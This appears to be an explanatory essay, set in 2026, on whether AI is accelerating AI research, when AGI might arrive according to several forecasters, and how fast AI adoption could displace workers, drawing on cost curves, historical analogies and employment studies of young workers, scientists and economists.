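If AI makes researchers twice as productive, progress speeds up by 46%. But a company with more productive researchers has good reason to give them more compute. If it also doubles their compute, progress doubles, and AI's help explains only about half of the speed-up. By this reasoning, Tadepalli attributes less than 50% of Anthropic's speed-up to AI. AI arguably caused the extra spending too, but a speed-up that needs more chips at every step can't keep accelerating as easily as one that needs only better software.

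Anthropic's staff also seem to overestimate how much AI helps them. In informal polls in October, they reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows why even a sevenfold speedup would be surprising. By Greenblatt's formula, a company whose researchers work seven times as fast because of AI should be willing to give up 91% of its research compute to keep that AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers how much they would give up, the median answer was 30%, which implies that they work about 1.3 times as fast. But the question compared OpenAI's best models with the older GPT-5.2, so the answer leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. The true figure is probably above 1.3 and well below 7.

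The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason before they answer. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have had the same speed-up later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives this some support. Three of its four measures show faster progress since 2023, and reasoning models appear to be the cause. If nostalgebraist is right, METR measured a real acceleration but was wrong about what caused most of it.

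### How well models predict text

A few weeks after METR's assessment, OpenAI released data that seemed to show an even sharper change: the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, which is what developers first train it to do. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

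This may partly be catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this kind of training for two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the model the company produced around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On a graph, two years of delayed progress would look like a sudden acceleration, but the steep part would end once OpenAI had caught up.

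Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capabilities and GPT-4o scored 127.

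The reverse seems to be happening now, because OpenAI's loss has broken its old trend while two broad indices of capability have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR offered a hypothesis to explain the mismatch, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Until someone explains the mismatch, the fall in loss shouldn't change anyone's forecast date by much.

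### Work that is hard to specify

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Tadepalli's main objection to the November forecasts is that the AI Futures model treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI as one more milestone in AI research. People who expect AGI much later usually think this step will be slow, because AI will need data from fields outside AI research, and METR's findings provide no evidence on whether they are right.

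Suppose a company wants AI to run hospitals better than the best managers do. It can test a thousand new training methods in a week, but it may take three years to find out whether reorganising a hospital made its patients healthier. Superhuman AI researchers wouldn't shorten that wait. They might instead invent a way of learning that needs far fewer examples. This must be possible, since human managers learn from a handful of hospitals, but nobody knows how hard it would be to find.

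The direct evidence on judgment is thin and mixed. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, though the problems had answers a computer could check. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks. AI could therefore take over AI research in 2027 and still need many years to match people at managing, governing or choosing a strategy.

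Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay, debated the dates with Kokotajlo in late November. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they agreed on more than he had expected. The table lists their forecasts with the others from 2026. All the forecasts are about what AI can do, and employers may take years longer to use it.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
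| --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP experts, spring | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks | 2050 if before 2100 (middle half 2039–2065) |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring | The same | 2047 if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Kokotajlo, November | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
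| Erdil, November | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The LEAP panel answered before most of the year's mathematical results and before METR's assessment, so its members would probably give earlier dates now. The November forecasters had newer evidence, but they are a few people who have spent years thinking about fast progress, and some changed their dates by more than a year within three months. A date in the 2030s is a reasonable middle guess, with a serious chance of AGI before 2030 and a serious chance that AI won't match people at hard-to-specify work until after 2050.

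Erdil has argued with co-authors that the future of AI is already written, yet he thinks full automation is as likely to come after 2040 as before it. If no AI outperforms every expert by the start of 2029, Kokotajlo will have overestimated the speed of progress, as Simon did. But missing that date would be hardly any evidence against the outcome that Kokotajlo and Erdil both expect.

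## From capable AI to replaced workers: how fast adoption can go

People could keep their jobs for years after AI becomes able to do them. A firm of tax advisers, for example, might keep its advisers even after software can do all their work. The software may cost more to run than the advisers cost to employ. The firm may keep its records in old systems that the software can't read, and the law may require a licensed person to sign each return. The partners will want to know who pays if the software makes a mistake, and some clients won't trust it. If every other firm wants the same software, there may also be too few chips and too little electricity to run it.

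### When AI becomes cheaper than a worker

In October 2025, Thompson and colleagues wrote that many tasks would cost orders of magnitude more to do with AI than with people. How long such a gap lasts depends on how fast AI's costs fall. If AI costs R times as much as a worker, and its cost falls by a factor of f each year, the two cost the same after

log R ÷ log f years.

Suppose AI costs 1,000 times as much as a person for some task. If its cost halves each year, AI will cost about the same as the person in ten years, since ten halvings divide the cost by 1,024. If its cost falls tenfold each year, that will take three years.

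| AI's cost relative to a worker's | Cost halves each year | Falls 4.6-fold | Falls tenfold | Falls 50-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 3 years | 1.5 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 4.5 years | 3 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 years | 9 years | 6 years | 3.5 years |

The 4.6-fold column comes from figures that Thompson and colleagues cite for 2014 to 2023. Over that period, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, and more efficient hardware contributed another factor of 45. Together that is about a millionfold gain in nine years, or about 4.6-fold a year.

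Those figures are for training models. The price of using them has fallen even faster. In March 2025 Epoch AI compared the prices of models that reached the same score on a benchmark. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest falls were recent, so they may not last. They may also overstate the savings for an employer, because a small, cheap model can match an older one on a benchmark and still be worse at the job. And an AI agent that works for hours uses far more text than a chatbot that answers one question, so a task can stay expensive even as the price per word falls. Even so, for work done on a computer, a yearly halving of the price looks too slow, and a tenfold fall each year seems a reasonable guess.

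Cheaper AI helps less if a person has to check what it produces. Suppose a worker charges $100 for a report, and checking an AI's version costs $40. The firm saves money once the AI costs less than $60, but it still pays $40 for checking even if the AI is free. Tawil points out in *The AI Labor Debate* (2026) that people may still have to check all of a model's work when it is right 99% of the time. So past a certain point, making AI more reliable will replace more people than making it cheaper.

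### How a slow estimate from 2024 has aged

In 2024 Maja Svanberg and colleagues, including Neil Thompson, studied tasks that computer vision could already do. Thompson and colleagues summarise the result as showing that employing people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Twenty years of halving would cut that cost about a millionfold, so the summary must describe the tasks least worth automating rather than a typical task.

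There were many such tasks because a vision system had to be trained for each particular job. Suppose a system costs $500,000 a year to build and maintain. A factory with twenty inspectors on $40,000 each would save money immediately by replacing them. But a small dairy that spends $500 a year on having someone check cheeses for mould would pay a thousand times as much for the system.

General-purpose models have removed much of that gap. The dairy can now send a photograph to a model it did not have to train, and the model's developer can spread the cost of training over millions of customers. The 2024 estimate now looks far too slow as a forecast of when machines will judge images more cheaply than people. It has been more accurate for the rest of the job, since somebody still has to mount the camera, connect it to the production line and remove the bad cheese.

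### Why factories took forty years to use electricity well

In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan describes four phases between an invention and its effect on the economy. Models improve, companies turn them into products such as coding agents, the first users try them out, and finally organisations change to suit the technology. He thinks the last phase is the slowest and has little to do with the price of AI. He expects it to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun, even in software.

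His main example is electricity. Factory owners first swapped their steam engines for electric ones and kept the belts and gears that carried power around the building, which didn't work well. The large gains came when they realised that electricity could deliver power wherever they wanted it, and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. The full change, which also required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers, took forty years.

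He sees the same problem in software companies. Coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, and testing, maintaining and being accountable for it. If AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, the same engineers would finish only 1.5 times as much work.

Cheaper work can also lead customers to order more of it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of today's AI, predicted a decade ago that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but their numbers have grown. Translation is a harder test because AI can do much more of the job. Narayanan says that machine translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago and that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. These examples show that a profession can keep its workers even when AI can do most of the job, but they don't show what happens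 once AI can do the rest. Translators could also be earning less even though their number is stable.

Narayanan concludes that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because the remaining obstacles are outside the lab. A model release doesn't change a licensing law or shorten the ten to fifteen years that clinical trials can take. Tawil adds that many companies keep their data in dozens of incompatible programs, and nobody has settled who is liable when AI makes a serious error.

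Narayanan says his account holds unless some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors), makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He doesn't think recursive self-improvement would be enough by itself, because even if a company achieved it next year, hospitals would still need their trials. The improved AI would also have to be able to remove the obstacles outside the laboratory.

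### Firms built around AI

Unlike an electric motor, AI might be able to redesign the workplace it is installed in. It could read a firm's old software, write programs to connect different systems, ask employees how they handle unusual cases, and propose a new way to organise the work. An AI that can do all intellectual work can do everything a management consultant does, so there is little reason to expect firms to take as long to adapt to it as they did to electricity.

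Existing firms could still be slow to replace workers, because managers are unlikely to hurry to abolish their own departments. New firms built around AI would not have this obstacle, and Tawil lists competition from them among the reasons to expect rapid layoffs. If such firms have 1% of a market and their share doubles every year, they will have half of it in less than six years, even if no established firm changes anything. If their share grows by 25% a year, it will take them about eighteen years.

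Which of these is closer depends on the industry. A new translation agency needs little more than customers, while a new hospital needs a building, a licence and patients who trust it with their lives. Liability could hold back new firms more than old ones, since insurers will want several years of claims data before they offer cheap cover for an AI's mistakes. But even where the law requires a licensed professional, a new firm might employ one tax adviser to sign the returns that fifty used to prepare.

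Two tests that Tawil describes suggest that today's AI isn't ready to run such firms. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks from 44 occupations that take people an average of seven hours. On a sample of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as good as or better than a professional's 83% of the time. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that take a person several days. As of March 2026, the best system it had tested matched the human standard on only 4.17% of them. Both numbers are probably out of date because newer models are stronger, but the difference between them is a good reason not to infer from a high score on separate tasks that AI can complete a whole project.

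A shortage of chips could slow both new and old firms. The world's AI chips in July 2026 could have replaced about 4.4 million people if replacing one person takes 10¹⁶ operations per second, or 4.4 billion if it takes 10¹³, so the shortage could last for years or never become serious. Carollo and colleagues find that the data centre boom has already pushed up the price of memory chips. In Restrepo's model, scarce compute would make the transition smoother for workers because wages would adjust gradually.

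### Which tasks machines take first

Until AI can do a whole job, its effect on the people in that job depends on which parts it leaves to them. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* compares two kinds of office worker who, forty years ago, both seemed likely to lose their jobs to computers.

| Occupation | Change in wages | Change in employment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −32% |
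| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% |

Accounting software took over filing and simple arithmetic, leaving clerks with the accounts that were hard to reconcile. Fewer people could do this work, and those who could earned more. Scanners and inventory software, by contrast, took over the tracking and pricing that had required training. The remaining work was mostly counting and stocking shelves, which far more people could do, so employment grew and wages fell.

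Under Autor and Thompson's expertise framework, wages tend to fall when automation takes over a job's expert tasks and can rise when it takes over the routine ones. They tested this on 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018, measuring expertise by how specialised the vocabulary was in each task's description. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%. This is a correlation, so some of it may have other causes, but it explains why counting the tasks AI can do is a poor way to predict pay.

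For example, if AI fills in the forms and tax advisers only argue difficult cases with the authorities, there will be fewer advisers and they will earn more. But if AI applies tax law better than they do and their remaining work is to reassure clients, anyone with a pleasant manner can compete for their jobs.

The same software can have both effects within one profession. Writing routine code distracts senior software engineers from designing systems, but it is the main skill junior engineers are paid for. Autor and Thompson therefore expect AI to raise senior engineers' pay and lower juniors' pay, while possibly letting more people into the profession. In health care, AI that diagnoses illnesses could reduce doctors' pay and increase nurses' pay, if the law lets nurses use it.

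Autor and Thompson developed their framework for partial automation. Once machines can do both the expert and the routine tasks, people have nothing left to specialise in. Autor and Thompson take that possibility seriously, but they expect new expertise to emerge, as it has in the past. About 60% of American workers in 2018 were in specialities that did not exist in 1940. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will have jobs much like today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050.

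### Fewer jobs for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study, is the best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment. It uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The study followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and grouped occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

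They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

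Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and some differences between occupations began before ChatGPT's release. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it persists when they leave out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so neither a slump in technology nor expensive borrowing explains it well.

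So far, employers of young workers in exposed jobs have mostly cut hiring and left base pay alone. This fits poorly with Autor and Thompson's suggestion that AI might lower the pay of junior programmers and bring more people into the field. The study doesn't test their framework directly, because it covers many occupations and pay often takes longer to change than hiring. But the result fits the simpler theory that firms need fewer beginners when AI does what beginners used to do.

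*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) did not find the same effect in a national survey. Unemployment among recent American graduates was not unusually high in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it hadn't risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one as unemployed didn't change these results.

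Both studies could be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a sales assistant reduces employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. Together they suggest that AI may be changing which jobs young people start in but has not yet left many of them without work.

### Scientists and White House economists

Scientists use AI more than people in most other occupations do, so their work may show early what will happen elsewhere. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain and analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Nearly half of the researchers used AI every day. They estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week on average, and they spent most of that time on more research.

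Some of the work has moved to a later stage. Many of the researchers said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. AI can suggest a hundred promising compounds in an afternoon, but a laboratory still has to make and test them. The researchers also spent a lot of time checking AI's output. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report a separate study of 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of its answers, for instance to have it check or revise something, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise.

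Google and OpenAI ran these studies of their own products, and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. Still, seven hours is about a sixth of a working week, and the scientists did not use that time to work less. For now, AI seems to be increasing the amount of science that people attempt rather than reducing the number of scientists.

The economist Jason Furman ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had a staff of about 35, from 2013 to 2017. In October he told Axios that if he had to choose between twenty of its economists and today's AI, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. After many colleagues objected, he went further in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), writing that about ten people with AI could do most of what the 35 had done.

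He bases this on the tasks involved. As a junior member of the council in the 1990s, he analysed data and wrote memos and speeches, and he thinks AI could now do 95% of that work. As chair, he spent most of his time in meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress, which AI can't do. Seniority alone doesn't protect people. He thinks junior staff at the neighbouring National Economic Council, who run meetings and build coalitions, are mostly safer than some economists with decades of experience.

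*Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collected the replies. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, said that its work depends on reading the room, and that AI is bad at this. Casey Mulligan, an economist in the Trump administration, had built AI tools at two federal offices. He found that the offices needed more economists afterwards, because faster research led people to ask for more of it. Mulligan is reporting what happened, whereas nobody has tried to run the council Furman imagines. Both could still be right, because Furman's estimate is about repeating a fixed amount of past work. The number of economists would then depend on how much more analysis the government wanted to pay for.

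Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, asked where senior economists will come from if nobody hires junior ones. Furman's staff went on to run parts of the Treasury and other institutions. Autor and Thompson think that schools, apprenticeships and something like medical residencies could replace the training people now get in their first jobs. Someone has to pay for that, but employers who expect AI to do senior work in ten years have little reason to. If those employers are wrong about AI, experienced people will be scarce when they are needed to check AI's work.

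### A short, a middle and a long transition

How long the transition takes depends on which of these obstacles turn out to be serious. The table gives rough guesses for the time between AI becoming able to do all intellectual work and employers using people for hardly any of it, excluding work that customers or the law reserve for people.

| Transition | Length | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
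| Short | About 5 years | AI's costs fall at least tenfold a year, chips are plentiful, AI does most of the reorganising, and new firms can take customers from old ones without much legal resistance |
| Middle | 10 to 20 years | AI is cheap, but established firms keep most of their customers, and liability and licensing rules change slowly |
| Long | 40 years or more | Organisations adapt as slowly as they did to electricity, people still check most of AI's work, or chips stop getting much cheaper |

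Tawil finds similar disagreements among current forecasters, though their timelines start from today. Those he calls "the alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of office work within about a decade. "The patient", including Narayanan, expect several decades or more. A third group, "the excited", expect AI to create more work for people than it removes. Their best evidence comes from technologies that left people something to do better than the machine, so it supports their view well only for the years before AI can do everything.

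The long transition seems implausible for work that people do entirely on computers, because AI that can do any intellectual task could also help companies adopt it. It is more plausible in medicine, courts and government, where a mistake can ruin someone's life and the people who write the rules may belong to the profession those rules protect. Translation and programming could go through the short transition while hospitals go through the long one. For most office work, the middle one seems most likely.

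How long adoption takes also depends on when capable AI arrives, because firms are already adapting to the AI they have. If AI could do all intellectual work by 2030, most firms would barely have started to reorganise and might need another twenty years. If it took until 2045, they would have spent two decades connecting their systems, settling who is liable and learning what to trust, and might need only five more. In both cases, employers would stop needing people for this work in about 2050.
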